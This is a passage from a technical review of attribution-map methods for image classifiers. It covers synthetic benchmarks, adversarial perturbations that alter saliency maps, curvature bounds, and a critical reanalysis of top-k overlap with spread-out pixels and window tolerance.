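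Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blacked out the null block. This is the fourth situation, except that the part the model ignores is the null block instead of a wing. A correct map would therefore concentrate on the digit, but the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks. Only the digit was highlighted by the gradients of networks trained robustly, meaning on images altered to fool them.

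Shah and colleagues call the error feature leakage. The gradient reflects how the score would change if pixels changed, and a digit-like stroke in the null block would affect the score because digits sometimes appear there. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of standard networks did not highlight the null block. Integrated Gradients and four other methods also highlighted the null block in the original images.

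They also prove that leakage can occur in an idealised network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. If each image has ten blocks and the signal is always in one of the first five, training can produce a classifier whose gradient is equally large in those five blocks and zero in the rest. The block with the signal then gets only a fifth of the gradient, even though it holds all the evidence in the image.

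A map can spread over two regions when only one matters, so spreading attribution out doesn't by itself make a map more complete. BlockMNIST can't be used to test for the opposite error, where a map highlights one region when two matter, because each image has only one informative block. Putting the same digit in both blocks would create two parts that are each sufficient for classification.

The companion test, DiffROAR, uses ordinary image datasets. The researchers rank the pixels of every image by gradient and make two new versions of the dataset, one with only the top $k$ percent of pixels and one with only the bottom $k$ percent. They train a new network on each and subtract the accuracies:

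$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A positive result means that the pixels with large gradients are more informative. Random rankings give zero on average.

For standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for a new network. Simpler networks had positive values on photographs of house numbers and values close to random on pictures of clothing. Robust networks had positive values on all four datasets.

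DiffROAR is poorly suited to images in which one part can substitute for another, because it retrains the network. If a head and a wing each identify the bird, a network trained only on heads and one trained only on wings both do well. The difference in their accuracy is zero, the same as for a random ranking. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit for datasets in which every feature is equally informative. But redundancy can't fully explain their results, because robust networks had positive values on the same datasets, which shows that some pixels were more informative than others.

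### Grids with cut connections

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, instead restricted what the network could use. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, using only those the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They then measured how much of a map's positive attribution fell in the cell that showed the class in question, which would be 25% for an even map.

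In the plain version of this test, the network processes the whole grid and pools all positions into one score per class, so a dog in one corner can legitimately affect the score for a similar dog in another. In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, which pools only the features from that photograph, so the other three cells cannot influence the score. An intermediate version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers on the whole grid, so some information still crosses the borders between photographs.

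On the plain grid, pixel-level gradient maps were nearly as likely to put positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. On DiFull they were almost perfect, but this result is nearly guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero.

In the DiFull test, Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. Grad-CAM averages gradients across the image, so it gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears. Grad-CAM++ and other methods with one weight per feature map also highlighted both cells. This weakens the case for Grad-CAM++ in the photograph of three swans, where the map may highlight an extra swan because that swan resembles the others, whether or not the classifier used it.

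The disconnected cells are again parts that the model does not use, and this time that is certain. Which parts matter within the target cell is still unknown. A map with all its positive attribution on a bird's beak scores 100%, as does one that covers the whole bird, and Rao and colleagues say they cannot judge which is correct. The follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), uses the same three settings.

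### A network with hand-set weights

A network can ignore a clue that the designers of its training images meant it to use, so designing the images is not always enough. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with two training images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had round objects in both places. The trained network classified both images correctly. It also got both right when shown only the objects near the edge, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central objects.

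A benchmark that counted both objects as important would have marked an edge-only map as incomplete, even though the map was correct. Two images are a very small training set, but the result fits the earlier account of gradient starvation, in which one sufficient clue leaves little training signal for another. The result also casts doubt on benchmarks that treat a whole shape as important, because a network could recognise a triangle by one corner.

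Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their main network by hand. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network must name the colour with the most pixels. It detects each colour and counts its pixels, so every red pixel adds 1 to the raw score for red. After the softmax, pixels of the other three colours lower the probability of red. This is the additive situation, with one patch supporting the answer and three opposing it.

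AttributionLab is the only one of these tests that directly measures missed evidence when the parts' effects add up. Its recall is the share of the true importance that the map recovers, after the map's scores are rescaled so that the strongest is 1. If a red patch has 100 pixels and a map gives one of them a score of 1 and the rest 0.1, recall for that patch is 11%, even though all the attribution is inside the patch.

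The tests did not show gradient methods dropping whole patches. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline, mainly on precision, because it scattered attribution over the background. It passed when the baseline was the true background colour, which differs from black by only 20 levels per channel. Grad-CAM found the winning patch but missed the three patches that counted against the prediction, because it discards negative evidence by design. This omission matters if "important parts" include evidence against a prediction.

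A variant of the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10. Removing any one of them changes it to 9, but removing 30 at once leaves it at 10, which wrongly suggests that those pixels don't matter. Removing pixels one at a time or many at once can mislead, depending on the function. Integrated Gradients identified the right pixels in nearly every image.

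Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-set network to check the Insertion and Deletion tests. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They compared each test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking based on the known answer. For Insertion, the correlation was 0.42 in the first version and 0.02 in the second. For Deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This supports the earlier worry that a network's reaction to strange masked images can distort these tests' results.

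### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

There is still no test that uses images in which either of two parts is enough and a network known to accept either one. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no image benchmark that varies whether parts add up, substitute for each other or are all needed together.

Some recent benchmarks define importance in ways that can't separate the cases. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) estimates the importance of a component, such as an image patch, from the change in output when that component changes. *XAI-Units* (2025) includes a test that resets one feature at a time to its baseline, so, like FunnyBirds, it misses the importance of features that can substitute for each other. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses images of small block shapes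 in noise and counts the shape's pixels as the correct answer, without establishing how much each piece contributes.

The closest designs use tabular data instead of images. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) has a parameter that shifts the weight between an additive part and products of features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) defines eight scenarios, such as $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$, where the last term is zero unless both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are nonzero. The paper tests explanation methods on the true function as well as on models fitted to data, which separates the method's errors from the model's. One scenario is an exclusive or, in which two features cancel each other out, but none uses the maximum of several features.

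An image version would need only a small change to the AttributionLab network, which already counts coloured pixels. If $h$ is the count for a head colour and $w$ the count for a wing colour, one extra ReLU can compute $\max(h, w)$ or $\min(h, w)$ with the formulas given earlier, and adding the counts directly gives $h + w$. All three networks could be tested on the same pictures, so any difference between their maps would come from how each network combines the parts.

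## Perturbation attacks: how the mass moves

The most direct way to find brittleness is to search for the small change to an image that alters its map most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks of this kind. For an image $x$ and a network with fixed weights, they look for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

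Here $I$ is the map of absolute scores, rescaled to sum to one, and $D$ measures how much the map changes. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each colour value separately. The predicted class must stay the same because a map ought to change if the network predicts a different bird.

The search takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases $D$, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It then returns the image with the largest $D$ among those whose predicted class did not change. In a ReLU network, the search cannot find a direction that increases $D$, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus during the search and test the result on the original network.

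The perturbation attacks use three versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the original top-k pixels. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. The targeted attack raises the score of a region that the attacker chooses. A baseline for comparison adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ at random for each pixel.

The main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the SqueezeNet network, and maps from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. With $\epsilon = 8$, random sign perturbations alone left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place on average for all three methods. The two untargeted attacks changed the maps far more than random signs did, and by similar amounts. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack, which fits the earlier derivation. None of these perturbations changed the network's confidence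 significantly.

Ghorbani and colleagues present most of their results as plots, but Kamath and colleagues reran the attacks and reported numerical averages for Integrated Gradients with $k = 1000$.

| Change to the image | Top-k overlap: SqueezeNet, ImageNet | Top-k overlap: ResNet, flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Mass-centre attack | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.18 |

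Two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.02 for the ImageNet photographs and 0.06 for the smaller flower pictures. The top-k attack leaves hardly more overlap than this on ImageNet. The damage from random sign perturbations depends heavily on the network and the data, since they barely disturb the flower maps.

### The curvature account

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the attacks with the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$. To a first approximation,

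$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For a linear classifier, $H$ is zero, so no attack can change the gradient. The simplest classifier with curvature passes a weighted sum through a curved function, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. Every pixel's gradient then changes by the same fraction, $(w \cdot \delta)\, g''/g'$. An attacker maximises this change by moving each colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

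That sum grows with the size of the image. If $w$ has length 1 and spreads evenly over $d$ colour values, the sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The same $\epsilon$ can therefore have about seven times the effect on the photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues did find the CIFAR-10 maps harder to attack, but they used a different network for CIFAR-10 and counted the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, which raises the chance level to about 0.10.

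The example shows why size matters, but it can't produce a brittle map. If every pixel's gradient changes by the same fraction, the rescaled map and its top-k pixels stay the same. The map can change shape only if the network has at least two units that respond to different patterns of pixels.

Suppose the score is the sum of the outputs of two units, one that responds to the head and one that responds to the wing, with weights of equal total size. Each unit is a softplus with $\beta = 50$, which is nearly a ReLU. The head unit's input is 1, so its slope is almost exactly 1. The wing unit's input is −0.05, so its slope is 0.08. If a small change to the image raises the wing unit's input to 0.05, its slope rises to 0.92. The wing's share of the gradient rises from 7% to 48%, but the score rises only from 1.00 to 1.05.

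If both units read pixels on the head, in different patterns, the same arithmetic rearranges the scores within the head. Curvature affects how far a map can change, but it does not determine whether the mass leaves the part. The Hessian is also only a rough guide to the size of the change. In this example, it predicts that the wing unit's slope will rise by 0.35, but the slope rises by 0.85. In an exact ReLU network, the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and slopes change only at the corners, where a unit switches on or off.

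In the one-unit classifier, the input change that most disturbs the gradient also has the greatest effect on the score. In deeper networks these can be different changes, so an attack can alter the map without changing the class. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the directions of these two changes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be orthogonal. Two random directions in so many dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal, so this shows little more than that the gradient and the score need not be most sensitive to the same change.

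### Steering a map to a chosen target

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match a target picked in advance. In one example they altered a photograph of a dog until its map looked like the map of a cat. In another, the map displayed a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it. With $h$ for the map, $h^t$ for the target and $f$ for the network's output, they minimised

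$$\|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the whole output nearly constant, not just the predicted class. The experiments covered attacks on six attribution methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. On the VGG network, the predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

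They also bounded the effect for the plain gradient. All images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Moving along a flat surface would not turn the gradient at all, so the map can only change as much as the surface bends. On a circle of radius $R$, for instance, moving a distance $s$ turns the perpendicular by $s/R$ radians, and $1/R$ is the curvature. For a softplus network, with $n$ for the gradient rescaled to length 1, their theorem is

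$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby and $C$ depends on the network.

The proof bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing this by the smallest gradient norm in the neighbourhood gives a bound on the curvature, and the proof then adds up how much the gradient turns along the path. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the score has levelled off, because a small gradient can change direction easily. For a true ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite, so the theorem gives no bound.

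Neither the Hessian account nor this bound contains a term for concentration. If concentration makes maps brittle, it must do so together with curvature, or because of how researchers measure the change.

### Reshuffling within a part and jumping to another

Top-k overlap ignores distance, so very different changes can produce the same low value. The cases below use a row of 100 pixels, numbered from 0, with the head in columns 20 to 39, the wing in columns 70 to 89 and background elsewhere. In the first three cases, ten even-numbered columns on the head share all the attribution equally. In the last, ten columns on the head score 1.00 and ten on the wing score 0.98, and the change to the image swaps these values.

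| What happens to the scores | Top-10 overlap | Shift of the centre, in pixels | Head's share of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| They move to the odd columns of the head | 0 | 1 | 100% before, 100% after |
| They move to the wing | 0 | 50 | 100% before, 0% after |
| Half move to columns 5–9, half to 49–53 | 0 | 0 | 100% before, 0% after |
| Head and wing swap ranks | 0 | 0.5 | 50.5% before, 49.5% after |

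In the first case, the attack reshuffles the mass, but the map still highlights the head. In the second, the mass moves to another part, and in the third it moves to the background. In the last case, the map hardly changes but the overlap drops sharply, as with the nearly tied wing pixels earlier.

The top-k attack rewards the first three changes equally, because it only requires the mass to leave the original pixels, whether it lands one pixel away or in the sky. It gives almost no reward for the last change. The mass-centre attack strongly rewards the jump to the wing, but gives no reward for the jump to the background, where the two halves balance and the centre stays in place. Only the targeted attack specifies a destination, so it produces a jump whenever the attacker picks a region away from the original mass.

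The published evidence mostly suggests that random-sign perturbations reshuffle attribution. Ghorbani and colleagues report that these perturbations did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, though local pockets of attribution were sensitive. When Kamath and colleagues reran the test on ImageNet, allowing a tolerance of three pixels in each direction raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.85, though this tolerance also makes accidental matches more likely.

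The deliberate attacks move mass further. With the same tolerance, the overlap rose only to 0.28 for the top-k attack and 0.40 for the mass-centre attack. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in a map's centre of mass matched the change people see better than overlap or rank correlation did, and that the mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. In their clearest example, a targeted attack moved the focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above it with all three attribution methods. They give no averages for targeted attacks because each image needs its own target, so the example shows that jumps to the background are possible but not how common they are.

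On flowers, the changes look milder. Kamath and colleagues show images with overlaps from 0.04 to 0.45 and observe that the changes stay within the flower. The mass therefore did not jump to the background in those pictures, though it could have moved from one petal to another. They also tried an attack that does not reward shifting a pixel by one position, and it worked less well than the original even by its own measure. That attack's failure to find larger moves does not prove they are impossible.

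Neither group outlined the object parts and reported each part's share of the mass before and after an attack. The rendered birds in FunnyBirds come with part outlines, so someone could measure this directly.

Researchers still use plain top-k overlap. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the maps of different networks that perform about equally well and treats lower overlap as stronger evidence that they base their decisions on different things. Low overlap would count as such evidence even if two networks both relied on a bird's head and their maps only picked out different pixels there.

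### What would show that concentration causes brittleness

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the link between concentration and vulnerability with one photograph of a flower. The 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution lie in a small region, and the top-k attack cut the overlap to 0.14. A single photograph can't show that a more spread-out map would have resisted the same attack.

A proper test would use many images with the same network, attribution method and $\epsilon$. For each image, a researcher would measure how concentrated the map was before the attack, for example as the smallest area that holds half of the mass, and how much mass the attack moved from one part to another. If concentration causes brittleness, the more concentrated maps should change more, even among images where the leading part is ahead by the same margin.

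That margin has to stay fixed because it affects both concentration and stability. In the earlier softened max, a wider margin and sharper competition both made the map more concentrated, but the wider margin also made it more stable, while sharper competition made it more brittle. A study that didn't control for the margin could find a positive link between concentration and stability, a negative one or none, depending on its images.

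In that toy model, the network and the gap together determine the concentration, so concentration cannot vary once both are fixed and has no separate effect. In real photographs it would still vary somewhat, since the mass on a head may sit on the beak alone or cover the whole head. Object size would also need checking, because a small bird gives a concentrated map regardless of any competition between its parts.

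Ghorbani, Dombrowski and Kamath and their colleagues do not report whether the concentrated maps were the ones that changed. They give individual examples or averages over images, and an average can't show this. Comparing methods would not settle the question either, because although Integrated Gradients resists attack better than the plain gradient, the two differ in much more than how concentrated their maps are.

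### The objection that attacks test the network

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object to using these attacks to evaluate attribution methods. Two images can look the same to a person while the network processes them differently, and a faithful map should then differ too. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the copies. They argue that attacks on maps therefore measure how well the network was trained, when they should measure the attribution method.

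Ghorbani and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the difference between the maps is "fundamentally due to the network itself being fragile". There is also evidence that the fragility of maps is connected to the fragility of predictions. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to match the gradient maps of a robust network, and the trained networks' predictions became harder to attack.

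Kiourti and colleagues propose to compare an image only with images that the network itself treats as similar. A second image $z$ qualifies if it is close to $x$ and the raw score of the predicted class is nearly the same:

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(z)| \le \tau, \qquad \|x - z\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance $\|g(x) - g(z)\|_2$ between the maps of such images, so lower is better. They produce the images by training a generative adversarial network for each original. One network generates images, and a second is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. The training loss also includes terms for the class and its score.

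The tests of OSR used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which compares each image with nearby training images of the same class, ranked them differently, putting Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the badly trained one.

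The stable ranking they wanted could arise simply because some methods produce larger scores than others, whatever the network. OSR's definition does not rescale the maps, so dividing every score by 100 would make a method look 100 times more robust without changing which pixels it highlights. The lack of rescaling may also explain why Integrated Gradients ranks among the less robust methods under OSR, when Ghorbani and colleagues, who did rescale, found it the hardest to attack. Even with rescaled maps, the distance is the same for the first three changes in the table above, so OSR cannot distinguish reshuffling from a jump.

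The network's outputs for the original and altered images can also differ more than the definition suggests. In their examples, Kiourti and colleagues allow the raw score to differ by up to 5. With two classes, a fall of 5 in one score can lower a probability from 99.9% to 87%. The printed formula for training the generator even penalises images whose score has fallen by less than the limit, which pushes the output away from the original's. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the output much closer to the original's and could still steer the maps, so changes in the output cannot account for their results.

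Holding the output constant does not remove the network's influence either. The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues covers images with exactly the same score, and how far the gradient turns between them still depends on how sharply the network's surface bends. Comparing two methods on the same network and the same pair of images comes closer to isolating the effect of the method. In the worked example under max, which was such a comparison, Integrated Gradients jumped while the Shapley values barely moved.

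## Choosing spread-out pixels: the proposal and what its numbers show

Kamath and colleagues illustrate their claim about concentration with a flower picture in which the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels crowd into a small region. As a remedy, they propose reporting 1,000 high-scoring pixels that are spaced apart. This changes only which pixels count as the top ones, not the network or the map's scores.

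The method selects pixels greedily. It takes the highest-scoring pixel, excludes every other pixel in a square centered on it, and repeats with the remaining pixels until it has selected $k$. With a spacing of $s$, the square is $2s + 1$ pixels wide. A spacing of 2 gives a 5 by 5 square, so any two selected pixels are at least three rows or three columns apart.

The earlier row of 100 pixels shows how spacing could help. Ten columns on the head scored 1.00 and ten on the wing scored 0.98, and a slight change swapped these values, which cut the top-10 overlap to 0. Suppose the wing's ten columns alternate with empty ones, as the head's do. With a spacing of 3, only five of the head's columns can be selected, so the other five pixels come from the wing. After the swap, the selection contains the same five columns from each part, so the overlap is 1.

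Spreading out the selected pixels reveals the wing only if they can't all fit on the head. With a spacing of 1, all ten head columns still fit, and the overlap still falls to 0. The wing also needs some attribution of its own, because spreading can only reveal parts that the map scored but the cut-off excluded. If Integrated Gradients gives the wing none, as under $\max(h, w)$, the selection takes five pixels on the head and fills the other places with zero-scoring pixels, regardless of location.

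Kamath and colleagues also claim that the greedy method finds the highest total score of any $k$ pixels that respect the spacing. They say that the allowed sets form a matroid, a structure for which greedy selection is optimal. A row of four pixels is a counterexample. Let the scores be 5, 6, 5 and 1, with $k = 2$ and a spacing of 1. The greedy method takes the 6, which rules out both 5s, and then has to take the 1, for a total of 7. Choosing the two 5s, which are not neighbours, gives 10.

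In a matroid, if one allowed set is larger than another, some member of the larger set can always join the smaller one. Here the two 5s form an allowed set and the 6 alone forms a smaller one, but neither 5 can join the 6. On an image grid, though, one selected pixel can displace at most four pixels that could have been selected together, and none of them scores higher than it does. So if no score is negative, the greedy total is at least a quarter of the best possible total. The error doesn't affect the overlaps that Kamath and colleagues report, which describe the greedy selection whether or not its total is the highest.

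### Counting a small shift as no shift

The other half of the proposal is window tolerance. With $S_k$ and $T_k$ as before, let $N_r(A)$ be all the pixels within $r$ rows and $r$ columns of some pixel in $A$, which is the union of squares $2r + 1$ pixels wide. There are two versions of the measure:

$$\frac{|T_k \cap N_r(S_k)|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S_k \cap N_r(T_k)|}{k}$$

The left formula gives the share of new top pixels that lie near an old one, and the right one gives the share of old top pixels that have a new one nearby. With $r = 0$, both equal the plain top-k overlap.

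In the row of 100 pixels, a tolerance of one pixel raises the overlap from 0 to 1 for the move from the even to the odd columns of the head. The overlap stays at 0 for the jumps to the wing and to the background, so the tolerance distinguishes a reshuffle within the head from a jump out of it. But it also stays at 0 for the swap between two nearly tied parts, although the map hardly changed.

The two versions can give different results. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Kamath and colleagues used $k = 100$ and a tolerance of one pixel. After the top-k attack, 94% of the old top pixels had a new one in the same place or next to them, but only 62% of the new top pixels were that close to an old one. Kamath and colleagues rely on the higher figure to argue that the attack makes mostly local changes on this dataset. The lower figure supports that claim much less strongly. The figures below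 use the share of new pixels unless stated otherwise.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a larger window never lowers the measure. That is reassuring, but it also means that the choice of $r$ needs a justification, because a window as large as the image would give any two maps a perfect score. For rank correlations, which use all the pixels, they first replace each score with the average over the window around it:

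$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{1}{(2r+1)^2} \sum_{(p,q) \in N_r(i,j)} a_{pq}$$

They prove that this averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so existing Hessian-based bounds on how much a gradient can change also hold for the averaged gradient. The proof alone doesn't show that averaged maps are more stable, because smaller scores also reduce the distance, as with OSR.

### From 0.14 to 0.95

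For the flower picture under the top-k attack, the reported overlaps are as follows.

| Pixels selected | No tolerance | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 highest-scoring | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 spread-out | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Kamath and colleagues call the rise from 0.14 to 0.95 a "drastic leap". Spreading alone adds 0.08 and tolerance alone adds 0.26, but together they add 0.81, so more than half of the rise appears only when the two are combined.

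The paper's appendix reports averages over many images, which let us separate the two ingredients. The rows below are for normally trained networks and Integrated Gradients, with a tolerance of two pixels for flowers, three for ImageNet and one for MNIST.

| Images | Change to the image | Plain overlap | Spreading only | Tolerance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Top-k attack | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
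| Flowers | Mass-centre attack | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Flowers | Random signs | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Mass-centre attack | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | Random signs | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | Top-k attack | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| MNIST | Mass-centre attack | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
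| MNIST | Random signs | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

On flowers, spreading alone helps a little against the top-k attack but makes the overlap much worse in the other two rows. On ImageNet, it adds 0.014 under the top-k attack and less than 0.005 under the mass-centre attack. On MNIST, it removes most of the overlap.

The full appendix tables also cover pictures of clothing, five more attribution methods and networks with other kinds of training. They contain 66 comparisons of plain and spread-out pixels without tolerance. Spreading raised the overlap in three of them, all in the table above. It lowered the overlap from 0.108 to 0.090 even for one of the ImageNet pictures that Kamath and colleagues chose as an illustration.

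When only exact matches count, spread-out pixels mostly survive an attack worse than the top pixels do. This is some evidence against the claim that crowding makes the top pixels vulnerable, since spread-out pixels should then survive better. But it isn't a clean test, because spacing makes exact matches harder for a reason unrelated to object parts.

### The domino effect of spacing

Suppose six pixels in a row score 10, 9.9, 9, 8.9, 8 and 7.9, with $k = 3$ and a spacing of 1. Greedy selection takes pixels 1, 3 and 5. If a tiny change swaps the first two scores, it starts with pixel 2, which rules out pixels 1 and 3, and then takes pixels 4 and 6. The overlap falls from 1 to 0, although the plain top three pixels stay the same.

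With a tolerance of one pixel, the overlap of the spread-out pixels returns to 1. Tolerance corrects for an instability that spreading creates, so it is reasonable to use the two together.

MNIST probably has an additional problem. A digit's strokes cover roughly a fifth of the image, which may be too little to hold 100 spread-out pixels. The rest of the selection would then have to come from the black background, where Integrated Gradients with the usual black baseline gives every pixel a score of zero. Because these pixels are tied, a small change to the image could replace them all. This would explain why the overlap of 0.17 is so close to the 0.13 expected for two unrelated selections, although Kamath and colleagues did not test the explanation.

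### What unrelated maps would score

Tolerance makes accidental matches more likely, and spreading out the top pixels makes them much more likely still. If 1,000 top pixels form a solid block of about 32 by 32, windows with $r = 2$ enlarge the block to 36 by 36, which is 8% of a 128 by 128 flower picture. If the same number of pixels are scattered over the picture, their windows cover most of it, so a new top pixel could land almost anywhere and still count as unmoved. This probably explains the large combined effect in the flower picture.

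The chance level is easy to estimate if the pixels fall independently of one another. For an image of $n$ pixels, and ignoring windows that the edge cuts off, the share of the image within the $k$ windows is about

$$c = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{(2r+1)^2}{n}\right)^k$$

The chance levels below are this reference's own calculation. The last column repeats the overlap reported under the top-k attack when both spreading and tolerance are used.

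| Images | Pixels in the image | Combined area of the windows | Chance level | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16,384 | 25,000 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | 51,529 | 49,000 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| MNIST | 784 | 900 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

On flowers, the chance level for plain overlap is 0.06. Spreading and tolerance together raise the chance level by 0.72, to 0.78, and the reported average by 0.77, from 0.18 to 0.95. On ImageNet, the reported 0.73 is only about 30% of the way from chance to a perfect score. On MNIST, the score of 0.66 is no better than chance.

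These figures are rough because real selections are not independent. Enforced spacing typically raises the coverage, since windows around spaced-out pixels overlap less. Kamath and colleagues don't state which spacing they used for the averages. If it was 2 for the flowers, the 3 by 3 squares around the selected pixels can't overlap, and the windows cover at least about 9,000 pixels, or 55% of the picture, however tightly the selected pixels cluster.

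Clustering on the object instead lowers the coverage of the whole picture. But it doesn't necessarily make accidental matches rarer, because the altered image shows the same flower and its top pixels probably cluster there too. If both selections were confined to the same 60% of the picture, placing the pixels independently within that area would give an overlap of about 0.92, before any effect of spacing. An overlap of 0.95 could therefore come from two maps that share little more than the flower's location.

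Kamath and colleagues do not report a baseline from unrelated maps, since their "random" rows show the effect of adding random noise to the same image. A proper baseline would compare each image's selection with the selection from a different image, using the same $k$, spacing and tolerance. To allow for a shared object, one could also shuffle the scores within the flower's outline. The first test needs only maps the researchers already had, and the second also needs the outlines.

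Spread-out pixels may also be misleading as an explanation. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 pixels at a spacing of 2 need a compact region of roughly 9,000 pixels, more than half of the picture. If the flower is smaller than that, some of its "top" pixels have to come from the background. A viewer would then see an even scatter of dots, which looks reassuring even though many of the dots are on grass.

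### What tolerance does show

The results without spreading are easier to interpret. On ImageNet, tolerance restores far more of the overlap after random noise than after the deliberate attacks. The original maps come from the same network and dataset in each case, so the windows around their top pixels should cover about the same area. The difference must then come mostly from where the new top pixels are. The overlap after random noise, 0.85, also exceeds the 0.61 that pixels scattered over the whole image would reach.

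This supports the earlier conclusion that random noise mostly reshuffles the top pixels locally, although the plain overlap of 0.31 made the effect look like serious damage. Kamath and colleagues are right about this, and it is the most useful result in the paper. Measuring overlap with a tolerance doesn't distinguish a pixel that moved two places from a different pixel nearby that rose to the top, but the distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to know which part of a bird the map highlights.

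Another experiment, which added one fixed noise pattern to every image, supports the point. On MNIST, the fixed pattern cut the plain overlap to 0.59, compared with 0.75 for fresh noise on each image, so a pattern unrelated to the image looked like a fairly good attack. On flowers, the fixed pattern did less harm than fresh noise, with an overlap of 0.93 compared with 0.82, so how much plain overlap exaggerates the harm depends on the data.

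They go further in their conclusion, writing that "the fragility of attributions is an effect of using fragile robustness metrics". The ImageNet results contradict this. After the top-k attack, 72% of the new top pixels were more than three pixels away from every original top pixel, and no correction for small shifts accounts for them.

The spread-out pixels also got their good scores in experiments where no attack targeted them. The top-k attack pushes attribution away from the plain top pixels instead. Kamath and colleagues leave stronger attacks on their measures to future work, so the combined score doesn't yet measure how well the spread-out selection would withstand an attack designed to disturb it.

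### Normal and adversarially trained networks

Kamath and colleagues also compared normal training with adversarial training (the robust training on altered images mentioned earlier) and with training that penalises changes in the Integrated Gradients map. These are the average overlaps for flowers under the top-k attack, with a two-pixel tolerance where it applies.

| Training | Plain overlap | Tolerance only | Both |
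|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Penalty on map changes | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

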